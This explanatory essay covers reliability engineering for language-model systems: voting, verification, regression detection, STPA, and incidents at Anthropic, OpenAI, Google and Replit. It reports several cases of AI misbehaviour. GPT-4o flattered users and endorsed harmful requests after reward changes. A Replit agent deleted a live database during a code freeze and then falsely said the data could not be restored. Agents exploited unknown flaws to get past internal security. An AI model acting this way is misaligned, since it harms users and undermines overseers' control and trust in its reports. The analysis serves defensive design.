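The 27 programs shared mistakes even though their programmers had no contact with each other. Agents that can see each other's work can also fail together by conforming to the group. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which agents working in a group adjusted their behaviour to fit the consensus.

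Votes therefore can't be treated as independent when agents discuss the answer before voting. In MAKER, no call receives another call's reply to the same step. A team that uses voting should keep that separation, even though many multi-agent systems are built around conversation.

### The Six Sigma Agent

Motorola developed the Six Sigma quality programme for manufacturing in the 1980s and set a target of at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Patel and colleagues claim to have reached that target with language models. Their system splits a job into small actions and collects five answers to each from a mix of three inexpensive models. It groups similar answers and accepts the largest group if it has at least 60% of the votes. Otherwise it collects more votes, up to 13. They report 3.4 errors per million actions on invoices, support tickets and contracts, using models with a 5% error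 rate.

The figure appears to be calculated rather than measured. The paper's appendix derives it from the probability that most of 13 independent votes are wrong, and never gives the number of actions tested. Supporting such a claim by testing would take about 880,000 actions without an error. The formula also gives about 1.0 per million for 13 votes, not the reported 3.4. The Six Sigma target is also 3.4 per million.

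The system also seldom uses 13 votes. Under the 60% rule, it accepts a wrong answer immediately if three of the first five votes agree on it. With independent errors at 5%, at least three of the five answers are wrong about 1,160 times per million. If those wrong answers match, which is the worst case that the formula assumes, the system never collects the additional votes.

Correlation makes the claim much weaker. Patel and colleagues give a bound that accounts for it:

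error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × error rate with independent votes + ρ × error rate of one model

Here ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. The paper reports a low value of about 0.08 for models from different companies. Yet 0.08 × 5% is 0.4%, so the paper's own bound allows 4,000 errors per million, more than 1,000 times the advertised rate. With 13 votes, the bound stays below 3.4 per million only if ρ is under about 0.00005. The paper's conclusion that a correlation as high as 0.99 would be tolerable comes from a mistake in solving the formula.

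Von Neumann's point about the last component also applies here, because after the vote a single model call picks the best answer from the winning group. The system groups replies by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. Two replies that differ only in "30 days" and "60 days" could easily end up in the same group, and the final call alone would then determine the deadline.

Redundant calls can still help show when a person should review a decision. In one of the paper's case studies, the models split 3 to 2 on how serious a security problem was, and the disagreement prompted a person to review it. Patel and colleagues accept that voting can't correct an error that all the models share. A shop could reasonably ask three models about an unusual refund and pass the customer to a person if the models disagree, but their agreement wouldn't prove that the answer was right.

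### Checking an answer instead of voting on it

At move 10,241, a few lines of code could have been more useful than 18 votes. Voting measures only how often the models give an answer, whereas a program that checked each move against the rules would have immediately rejected placing disk 13 on top of disk 2, no matter how many replies proposed it.

Checking outputs with a program removes the need for independent errors. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of producing a valid proof of some statement, and a program can verify every line of a proof. The model will need about 100 attempts on average, and the program will reject the invalid ones. If the model makes the same mistake every time, it produces no valid proof, but nobody is misled. Voting among the same attempts could easily pick an invalid proof that the model produces often.

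Engineers use this method on real software to prove, for example, that a program meets its specification. People have done this for decades, but it is slow work, and the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. If a language model writes the proofs, its errors don't have to be rare or independent, because a proof counts only if the checker accepts it.

A proof establishes only the property that somebody specified. Suppose a proof shows that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is a strong guarantee, since testing could rarely cover all those inputs, but it doesn't cover larger inputs, and the program could still calculate the wrong refund.

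In the Hanoi puzzle, a check for legal moves would have caught the mistake at move 10,241, but it would accept a legal move in the wrong direction. A checker that caught both would have to include the strategy for solving the puzzle, and a program with that strategy can solve the puzzle without a language model. Mechanical checking is most valuable where a right answer is hard to find but easy to recognize, as with proofs.

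Some of the refund assistant's work can be checked like this. The shop can require that a refund not exceed the price paid, go to the original card, and be for an order still within the return period. Ordinary code can enforce these rules however the model arrived at the refund. There is no comparable rule for whether a paragraph about the returns policy will mislead a customer, so those answers still need the judge and the human graders. The rules also have to be correct. If a programmer copied the return period from the forgotten page, the checker would approve refunds on day 45 every time.

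## Quality losses that monitoring missed at Anthropic and OpenAI

A fault that spoils a few answers on some machines is much harder to find than a wrong return period in a checker, which causes the same mistake every time. Even the companies that build the models have trouble finding it. Three such faults lowered the quality of Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains how they arose and why the company took weeks to find them.

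### Three overlapping bugs

Anthropic runs Claude on chips made by Google, NVIDIA and Amazon, and sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Each kind of chip needs its own optimizations, so a fault can affect only some customers.

The first bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could accept much longer texts. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, and the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The share of misrouted requests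 peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and had deployed the fix everywhere by 18 September.

The second bug came from a wrong setting introduced on 25 August on the servers with Google chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters might appear in the middle of an answer to an English question, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The problem lasted until 28 August for two Opus models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4. Anthropic did not say what percentage of requests this bug or the third one affected.

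The third bug was in the code that chooses each token. Before drawing a token, Claude's software keeps only the most probable ones, typically enough to cover 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. The model is spread over many chips, which makes exact ranking slow, so Anthropic used a faster approximate method. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Parts of the program ran at different levels of precision and ranked different tokens first, so the engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround. It had also been hiding a worse fault, in which the approximate method returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes.

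Losing the top token can do a lot of damage. In the earlier example of the returns deadline, the right answer, "30", had a probability of 90%. Without it, every customer gets a wrong deadline, "60" in 70% of cases and "14" in the rest.

This fault appeared or disappeared with unrelated factors, such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it on Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of the incident, listed two problems as resolved on 9 September. Three days later, the company added that one of them had also affected Opus 3. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. They then switched to exact ranking, which no longer slowed the system much.

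### Why the tests didn't show it

Anthropic tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, and released new versions first to small "canary" groups. These checks did not reveal the problems users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If an agent writes a line of broken code, sees the error message and repairs it, a test that grades only the final program records a success, even though the user waited longer and perhaps paid for the extra tokens.

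The complaints were confusing because each bug had different symptoms and affected a different share of requests on each platform. Together, they looked like random inconsistency. To reproduce the faults, engineers needed conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, but privacy rules limited their access to these. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change to the traffic.

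Anthropic said it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. It developed new ones that more reliably distinguish a working system from a broken one, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment and planned better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

### How random variation hides a regression

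A regression is a loss of quality caused by a change. Suppose the refund assistant fails in 5% of conversations, and people grade a random 500 each week. They will find 25 failures on average, but the count will usually vary between 16 and 34 by chance. If a bug raises the failure rate to 6%, the average becomes 30. The team can't conclude much from a count of 30, because it would see 30 or more in about 18% of weeks without a bug.

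To plan a comparison, the team chooses how often it will accept a false alarm, commonly 5% of the time, and how often it wants to detect a real change. The second figure is the power of the test, and 80% is a common choice. With those settings, the number of graded conversations needed both before and after the change is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after the change, and 7.85 comes from the two choices, as (1.96 + 0.84)². The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many conversations.

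| Failure rate before → after | Conversations to grade on each side |
|---|---|
| 5% → 10% | 430 |
| 5% → 6% | 8,150 |
| 5% → 5.8% | 12,500 |
| 5% → 5.04% | 4.7 million |

People grading 500 a week would need 16 weeks after the change to detect a rise to 6%. A model judge can grade everything, but its mistakes make the difference harder to detect. The required sample grows from 8,150 to about 23,000 with the error rates assumed earlier for the shop's judge, which is still less than three days of the shop's traffic.

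The last two rows of the table simulate Anthropic's routing bug. They assume that the wrong servers double the failure rate of the requests they receive, from 5% to 10%. These rates are invented because Anthropic did not publish failure rates. When 16% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises to 5.8%. When 0.8% are misrouted, it rises to 5.04%, and no realistic amount of grading would detect an increase that small in the average.

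An error budget wouldn't have revealed it either. If the assistant normally fails in 4% of conversations and the same bug doubles that rate in 0.8% of them, the total rises to 4.03%. Even if the bug affects 16% of conversations, the total is only 4.64%, so the shop still meets its objective of staying within 5%.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI's best-known quality failure had a different cause. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In one exchange, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, a user pretending to have an eating disorder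 asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the model more sycophantic, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

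OpenAI's offline tests before release, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone and style, though nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems but no release test for sycophancy. It released the new version on the strength of the offline and A/B results, despite the testers' concerns.

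A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI's mistake worse by making the company more confident that users liked the update. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training, so the trial was hardly an independent check. The company treated clear evidence that users liked the answers as evidence that the answers were good for them. Anthropic's tests, by contrast, measured bad answers but weren't sensitive enough to detect a small increase in them.

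The shop could make the same mistake with its refund assistant if it measured success by customers' ratings. A customer who has had her shoes for 45 days will be happier to be told, wrongly, that she has 60 days to return them than to be told that she has missed the deadline. An assistant that promised everyone a refund would get excellent ratings and use almost none of an error budget based on them, at least until customers sent their purchases back.

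By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognized the problem with the model's behavior. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a problem lasting a few days could affect a very large number of people.

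OpenAI then changed its release rules so that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can now block a launch, as safety risks already could. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when an A/B test looks good. The company began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give detailed feedback. It also promised to announce small updates, because it had released this one without much explanation.

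These rules address the mistake OpenAI made, but giving testers' impressions more weight can also delay good releases. One incident can't show how often such misgivings are false alarms, and a company that let every one of them stop a release would seldom release anything. Testers' unease may be most useful as a reason to write a specific test. If OpenAI had asked the uneasy testers what felt wrong, then compared the old and new models on a few hundred requests for approval of bad ideas, it might have had a measurement to weigh against the update's popularity.

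### What went wrong again in 2026

Anthropic's remedies worked only in part. Its April 2026 report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces another month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The company could confirm immediately that the servers running the model were not at fault. That suggests it monitored them better than in 2025, though Anthropic doesn't credit the earlier remedies.

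On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code's models did before answering, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. The company's tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence and a large gain in speed. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to save money by deleting Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program keep deleting it at every later turn, so Claude continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

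On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words and its final replies to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss in quality. When engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop, and they removed the instruction on 20 April.

As in 2025, Anthropic had difficulty detecting the problem, this time in another part of the system. The changes affected different users at different times, early complaints looked like normal variation, and the company's tests didn't at first reproduce the problem. Anthropic responded by testing every change to the model's standing instructions more broadly, moving more staff onto the public version of the program, and gradually releasing any change that might reduce the model's intelligence in exchange for another benefit. Fortune (2026) reported that customers had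 cancelled subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's responses to their complaints.

Developers who notice a decline in quality often blame the model. *Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) summarizes a July 2026 study of coding agents that found this blame misplaced far more often than people had assumed, because the fault is frequently in the surrounding software. A team that monitors only the model will miss these faults.

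OpenAI had a second, much milder case of a reward signal with an unintended effect. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI noticed the increase but didn't find it especially alarming. The main cause was a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, that signal tended to favour answers that mentioned these creatures over other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting.

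No test had detected the goblins, just as none had detected sycophancy. OpenAI staff noticed them as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. The case is a weak test of the new blocking rules because few people would consider this problem serious enough to hold back a model.

### Staged releases

In a staged release, a team gives a new version to a small share of users, compares them with everyone else, and widens the release in steps if nothing goes wrong. If the shop sends 5% of its conversations to a new assistant, it collects 500 a day from that version. If every conversation is graded correctly, the team could detect a rise in failures from 5% to 10% within a day, but would need about nine days to detect a rise to 6%. A stage that lasts one afternoon would therefore reveal only very large increases in failures.

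A staged release might have limited the damage from the change to Anthropic's traffic on 29 August, since engineers could have seen misrouting increase on a small part of the service. It would also have helped with the foreign characters, provided the team had a check for them. But Anthropic already used canary groups and OpenAI's A/B test was a small release, so staging does little good without a metric that detects the problem. The stage also has to last long enough for the problem to occur. The March 2026 bug appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour, so a very short stage would have missed it.

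### Fixed probe questions

A team can also send the live system the same questions every hour and compare the answers with known good ones. Because the questions don't change, harder questions from customers can't explain a shift in the results. A short program can detect the foreign characters by flagging, for example, Thai letters in an answer to an English question. To look for the vanishing token, the team could ask questions where the correct next word is nearly certain. It would have to ask them on the live servers under varying load, because that fault appeared only with some batch sizes.

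Rare faults take many probes to detect. In October 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) described a week-long investigation of complaints about Codex. One finding was a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. At a rate of 0.25%, a team would need about 1,200 independent probe sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the bug at least once.

Probes that tested for flattery could have caught the sycophantic update, but no one thought to write any. The shop can easily write one in which a customer says she is sure she has 60 days to return her shoes, and the assistant has to tell her politely that she has 30.

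### Comparison by group

Comparing groups of users would probably have been the best way to find Anthropic's routing bug. If the wrong servers doubled the failure rate, the team could detect this by grading about 430 conversations from those servers and 430 from the right ones. Comparing conversations from before and after the change would require grading 4.7 million from each period. To compare groups, the team has to record which server, chip and software version handled each conversation. The same method could have exposed the March 2026 bug by comparing sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour with those that had not.

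OpenAI traced the goblin mentions to ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. The Codex investigators looked for links between how many users came back each hour and the hardware, software version, operating system and type of account they used. They also ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines, and removed those machines.

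A team that compares many groups will find some differences by chance. With 40 comparisons and a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect about two false alarms, so it needs a stricter threshold or a second sample to confirm what it finds. This method also can't detect a fault that affects everyone equally. Once OpenAI had given the new GPT-4o to all its users, it had no comparison group unless it had deliberately kept some users on the old version.

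The Codex investigators found several small problems but no single large one. An outside developer, johnzfitch, later found another. According to his *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a security measure that ran at every startup had caused a regression from 1 October 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in January 2026 after he reported the cause and how to reproduce it. OpenAI's evaluations had covered every version of the program from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, the first affected.

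Anthropic likewise credits users' reports for its repairs in 2026. Codex's feedback command now lets engineers trace a complaint to the machine that produced the answer, and the shop could attach the same information to complaints about its assistant. But unlike programmers, who can see their code break, the shop's customers can't tell when a deadline is wrong.

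## Losses that may never occur: Google's hazard analysis and a deleted database

Anthropic and OpenAI could withdraw their faulty updates, and most people who had received a bad answer could ask again. But once a stranger has read a customer's private messages, the company can't undo it, and some of the people who made error budgets standard practice no longer think a budget is the right tool for losses like this.

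One of them is Ben Treynor Sloss, who invented site reliability engineering at Google. In December 2024 he and his colleague Tim Falzone published *The Evolution of SRE at Google* with USENIX, a computing association. They wrote that error budgets had worked well for web services that stored little data themselves, but that Google's products now risk losses that must never occur, and so have "error budgets of zero". Their examples are privacy breaches, lost data and failures to comply with regulations.

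### A budget with nothing to spend

When the error budget is zero, the burn rate is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. A release freeze would begin only after the first loss, and even one loss is unacceptable. Until then, the indicator would stay at 100% even if the system were unsafe and had avoided a loss by luck.

In *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, a Google podcast episode, Snover recalled Treynor Sloss telling him he wanted the balance between reliability and new features that an error budget provides, but without the loss.

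Google's first book argued against 100% reliability as a target, except for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. Falzone and Treynor Sloss in effect add private data to those exceptions. They still credit error budgets with getting Google very far, and they don't suggest that the budget for slow pages should be zero.

### Safety as a control problem

Google has turned to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to prevent losses that must never occur. Nancy Leveson of MIT invented the method after running the experiment on 27 missile-defence programs with John Knight. STPA treats an accident as a loss of control rather than a chain of component failures.

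A controller is anything that acts on a process to keep it in a desired state. It can be a person, a program or a whole department. In the podcast, Klein gives the example of a person who controls a thermostat, which controls a boiler, which heats a room. A controller needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the process, and feedback to keep that model up to date. A thermostat in a sunny spot will switch the boiler off while the rest of the room is cold, because the feedback is wrong even though both devices work correctly.

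The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, and with what feedback. Next, it asks when each control action would be unsafe. Finally, it works out how each unsafe action could happen.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss if conditions are unfavourable. Falzone and Treynor Sloss stress that a system can stay in a hazardous state for a long time before anything is lost. For example, it may contain a bug that hasn't been triggered yet, or send alerts to somebody who has left the company. Engineers can use that time to look for the hazard, but if they wait for a failure, they often have almost no time left to find it.

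STPA recognizes four types of unsafe control action. The table applies them to the refund assistant.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't provide a necessary action | The assistant doesn't hand over a customer who reports a stolen card |
| The controller provides an unsafe action | It refunds an order to somebody who didn't place it |
| The action comes too early, too late or out of order | It pays before the warehouse has received the shoes |
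| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | It keeps retrying a refund that has already gone through |

The last of these can happen even when no part is faulty. Suppose the refund tool pays the customer immediately but takes a minute to confirm the payment, and the assistant has instructions to try again if it gets no confirmation within 30 seconds. The customer is then refunded twice, even though the tool processed each request correctly and the assistant followed its instructions.

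### The quota incident

Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate the method with an outage at Google in 2021. Google gives some of its internal services a quota of computing resources. A program called the quota rightsizer monitors how much each service uses and reduces the quota if the service consistently needs less. The reduction is an unsafe control action if the new quota is smaller than the service needs.

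An analyst then looks for causes in four places. The rightsizer might behave wrongly, or its feedback might be wrong or missing. The quota system might never receive the rightsizer's instruction, or might handle it wrongly. Google's engineers had put a lot of work into the rightsizer's own calculation but had given less attention to its feedback on what a service was using, which involved several data collectors and some complicated arithmetic.

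In 2021 the rightsizer received a wrong figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it did not notify anyone that a reduction was pending. It then applied the new quota and caused a significant outage. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes what appears to be the same incident and gives the delay as 30 days. He adds that there were signs of the coming change, but no engineer was monitoring them.

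A tighter objective for the rightsizer would not have helped, because the rightsizer calculated correctly from the number it had. According to Falzone and Treynor Sloss, the remedies involved redesigning other, seemingly unrelated parts of the system. The delay is also a warning for the shop, because if it holds large refunds for a day as a precaution, somebody has to receive the list of held refunds.

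The story is a better illustration of STPA than a test of it. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that their analyses have since anticipated similar problems in many systems, but they don't say that an analysis predicted this one, and causes are much easier to find after an outage. The same caution applies to an analysis on the blog Entropic Thoughts, whose author applied STPA to a system behind an outage at Amazon and concluded that it would have revealed the problems beforehand.

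Google now treats the subject as part of ordinary reliability work. The safety chapter in the second edition of its book, by Beyer and colleagues, opens with another case. For a day in 2019, people who searched Google Maps for places in Japan mostly couldn't find them. The engineers wrote a thorough postmortem that clearly explained the sequence of events. The chapter praises it highly but proposes a method for anticipating such incidents instead of reacting to them. Google is more cautious on its page about the theory behind STPA, where it says it is "exploring" the theory.

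### Parts that don't exist

In FMEA, analysts consider how each part of a system could fail, whereas in STPA they start from a loss and work out how the system could let it happen. A team using FMEA might well have listed "reports too low a figure" as a failure mode of the data collectors in the quota incident. It would have had more trouble finding the missing notification, because Google had never built the part that should have sent it, so that part wouldn't have been on the team's list. In an STPA control structure, the omission appears as a missing arrow from the quota system to the engineers.

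The diagrams are also small. Holthaus reports that a control structure for a Google system typically has 10 to 15 boxes. One analysis had only four, and as soon as the team had drawn them, it noticed that one controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions.

In the podcast, Snover goes further and calls STPA the only method he knows for finding losses that occur when every component works as intended. His example, the Boeing 737 MAX, doesn't fully fit, because in both crashes the flight software acted on false readings from a sensor. An FMEA could have listed the sensor's failure, but it was harder to foresee how the software would respond and what the pilots would understand of that response.

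FMEA ranks failure modes, and with measured rates it can estimate how many losses to expect, whereas STPA produces a long, unordered list of scenarios. The two methods can also complement each other, and *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, a paper on autonomous ships, mentions researchers who recommend using both.

### What the method costs and finds

Klein gives the most detailed example of what STPA found at Google, involving a system designed to add road closures to Google Maps. The design looked simple. A program would receive a file of all current closures, compare it with the previous file, and add any new closures to the map. The people who had seen the design were ready to approve it.

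Suppose the program tries to add a closure for a parade, and the attempt and all its retries fail. When the next file arrives, the parade is in both the new file and the previous one, so the program finds no difference and never tries again. Google Maps would then send drivers into the parade. The designers had assumed that the previous file matched the map, but the program had no feedback from the map.

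Klein and the developers found three flaws in the first hour and a half. They found seven in about 27 hours of work, shared among five engineers and including the time to correct the design. By then they had analysed only about a fifth of the control structure. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that each analysis of Google's most complex systems takes weeks of an engineer's time and that these analyses have found hundreds of scenarios.

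All these figures come from people who promote the method within Google, and nobody there appears to have compared it with an ordinary design review of the same length. It is also easy to overlook how much effort STPA takes to learn. Holthaus writes that about half the people who registered for a three-day workshop didn't attend, and that most of those who came never tried the method on their own systems.

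*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compares STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. At the University of Stuttgart, 21 students in groups of seven analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. Each group used a different method on each system.

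| Method | Share of safety requirements found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 88 minutes |

The students found about 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, and took 23% longer. The three shares add up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers added the lists together without merging duplicates. If so, longer lists score higher, whether or not the extra items matter. A requirement that all the groups missed would not lower any method's score. The comparison also uses only nine lists, written by students with little experience of safety analysis.

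Hospitals have used STPA too. Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, analysed a radiotherapy machine that follows a tumour as the patient moves. Their control structure had 21 control actions, from which they derived 108 unsafe control actions and 595 scenarios. They pursued only 61 of the scenarios, which they chose by asking the hospital's staff how interesting each one was. A scenario was interesting if it was new, hard to prevent or not covered by existing checks. This used the staff's time sensibly, but it could have passed over dangers that were serious but familiar.

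In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme also compared STPA with three other methods that look at whole systems. STPA identified more of the risks in a benchmark analysis than any of the three, and only one of them produced fewer false alarms. Only one analyst used each method, so the results may partly reflect differences in the analysts' skill.

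The evidence suggests that STPA finds many plausible dangers with reasonable effort. To set an error budget of zero, engineers would need to know that it finds all of them. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) acknowledges that completeness is difficult to assess for any hazard analysis, and suggests comparing the causes a team found with the hazards that occur over the system's lifetime.

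### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted the app's production database, which holds live data. SFist (2025) reproduces his 18 July post about the deletion and the reply from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. Lemkin wrote that it had happened during a code freeze. Masad confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data, and wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible".

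Several well-known details come only from the agent's replies to Lemkin. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it had wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, despite an instruction to make no more changes without explicit permission. Fortune (2025) adds that it attributed the deletion to panic over empty query results. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is also generated text, and doesn't establish what caused that behaviour.

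The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, which was false. Published accounts differ on how the data was recovered. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while Vanlightly, a software engineer, writes that he used Replit's rollback function. A Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. The Stack quotes Replit documentation that describes a rollback covering database changes.

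In STPA's terms, the loss to prevent was the permanent destruction of a customer's data, and the unsafe control action was a delete command sent to a database that held live records. The hazard existed long before that command. In an announcement carried by PulseAugur, Replit explained that its apps had until then used one database for both development and live customer data. An agent could therefore damage live data during ordinary development work, whether or not anyone had declared a freeze.

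The missing constraint was that an agent doing development work must not be able to change live data. Lemkin had expressed much the same rule in words, but no program enforced it. His instruction was part of the text from which the agent computed its next step. It may have made a deletion less likely, but the agent could still change live data.

The agent's false statement about recovery could have caused a second unsafe control action, the type in which a controller doesn't provide a necessary action. Lemkin got his feedback on whether he could restore the data from the same agent that had deleted them. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost data that he could have restored. A status page listing the available backups would have given him feedback that didn't depend on the agent.

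Replit responded by automatically separating the development and production databases, improving its rollback system and adding a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. It also made the agent better at consulting the documentation before answering, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025). Better use of the documentation should make false statements about rollback rarer, and separating the databases removes the agent's usual route to live data.

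Changes can still reach the live data, since developers eventually have to publish them. Replit warns in its current documentation that publishing database changes can require careful planning to avoid downtime or data loss. The danger is now concentrated in publishing, a deliberate step where a person can check what will happen.

### Permissions, confirmations and reversible actions

Suppose a platform runs a million agent sessions a month, and the agent wrongly deletes a live database in one session in 100,000. Ten customers a month would lose their databases. A model that made this mistake a tenth as often would reduce the number to one, but that customer would lose just as much. If the agent's login didn't work on live databases, no customer would lose data this way, however often the agent tried.

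A permission works because an ordinary program enforces it outside the model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the same principle to a safety-analysis tool that uses a language model. The paper treats the model as one of the tool's controllers and looks for unsafe actions, such as emailing a report before anyone has resolved the errors in it. It derives a rule from each hazard and ties each rule to a particular place in the tool's code.

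Permissions can also limit the size of a loss. The shop pays about 2,000 refunds a day, averaging $80 each, or about $160,000. If the refund tool stops at $200,000 a day until a person approves more, no mistake by the assistant can cost the shop more than that in a day. On a busy day in January, though, the tool might stop while customers with good claims are waiting. The limit also does little for a customer who doesn't get her $80.

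Confirmation steps suit actions that are sometimes necessary but dangerous. Lemkin had told the agent to show him all proposed changes first, but the agent could ignore that instruction too. In a real confirmation step, the database software blocks every deletion until it receives an approval that the agent can't issue. Microsoft's red team found that people are the weak point. Somebody who has approved a hundred harmless requests will probably not read the next one carefully. The shop should ask for confirmation rarely and show the person exactly what will happen, including details such as the amount and the recipient.

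If an action can be reversed, nobody has to foresee the mistake. When a database keeps deleted records for 30 days, an accidental deletion interrupts work but doesn't permanently lose the records, which is roughly what happened to Lemkin. The copies have to be out of the agent's reach, or the same mistake could destroy them too. Some losses, such as leaked messages, can't be reversed, so the shop has to prevent them by not letting the assistant see data it doesn't need.

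### Agents that got past the limits

All of this assumes that the limits hold. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (August 2026), the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein discusses a counterexample that OpenAI had presented at the Black Hat security conference. He recounts that the behaviour of AI agents led to security incidents at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents pursued their goals in ways a person would not have, using previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security.

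An agent's permissions are software, and software has flaws, so a team that gives capable agents a goal and limits has to consider that the agents may get around the limits while pursuing the goal. Removing access altogether is safer than relying on a rule to block it, because an agent can't use a password that isn't on its machine and will have trouble reaching a database it has no network connection to.

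Hochstein worries most about agents that control live systems. Some engineers want agents to respond first when something breaks, and to call a person only if they can't repair it. He expects this to work in many cases. But he predicts that agents will one day make a complicated failure worse while responding to it. People will then have to understand both the original problem and the agents' attempted repairs, perhaps while the agents are still trying to fix it. This is only a prediction, but preparing for it takes little effort. Before giving an agent this job, a team can make sure that one person can suspend all the agent's permissions at once, and practise doing so.

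### A hundred attempts

Error budgets also assume that past failures are a guide to future ones. That is reasonable for customers, whose questions don't depend on which ones the assistant gets wrong. An attacker looks for exactly those questions, and can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

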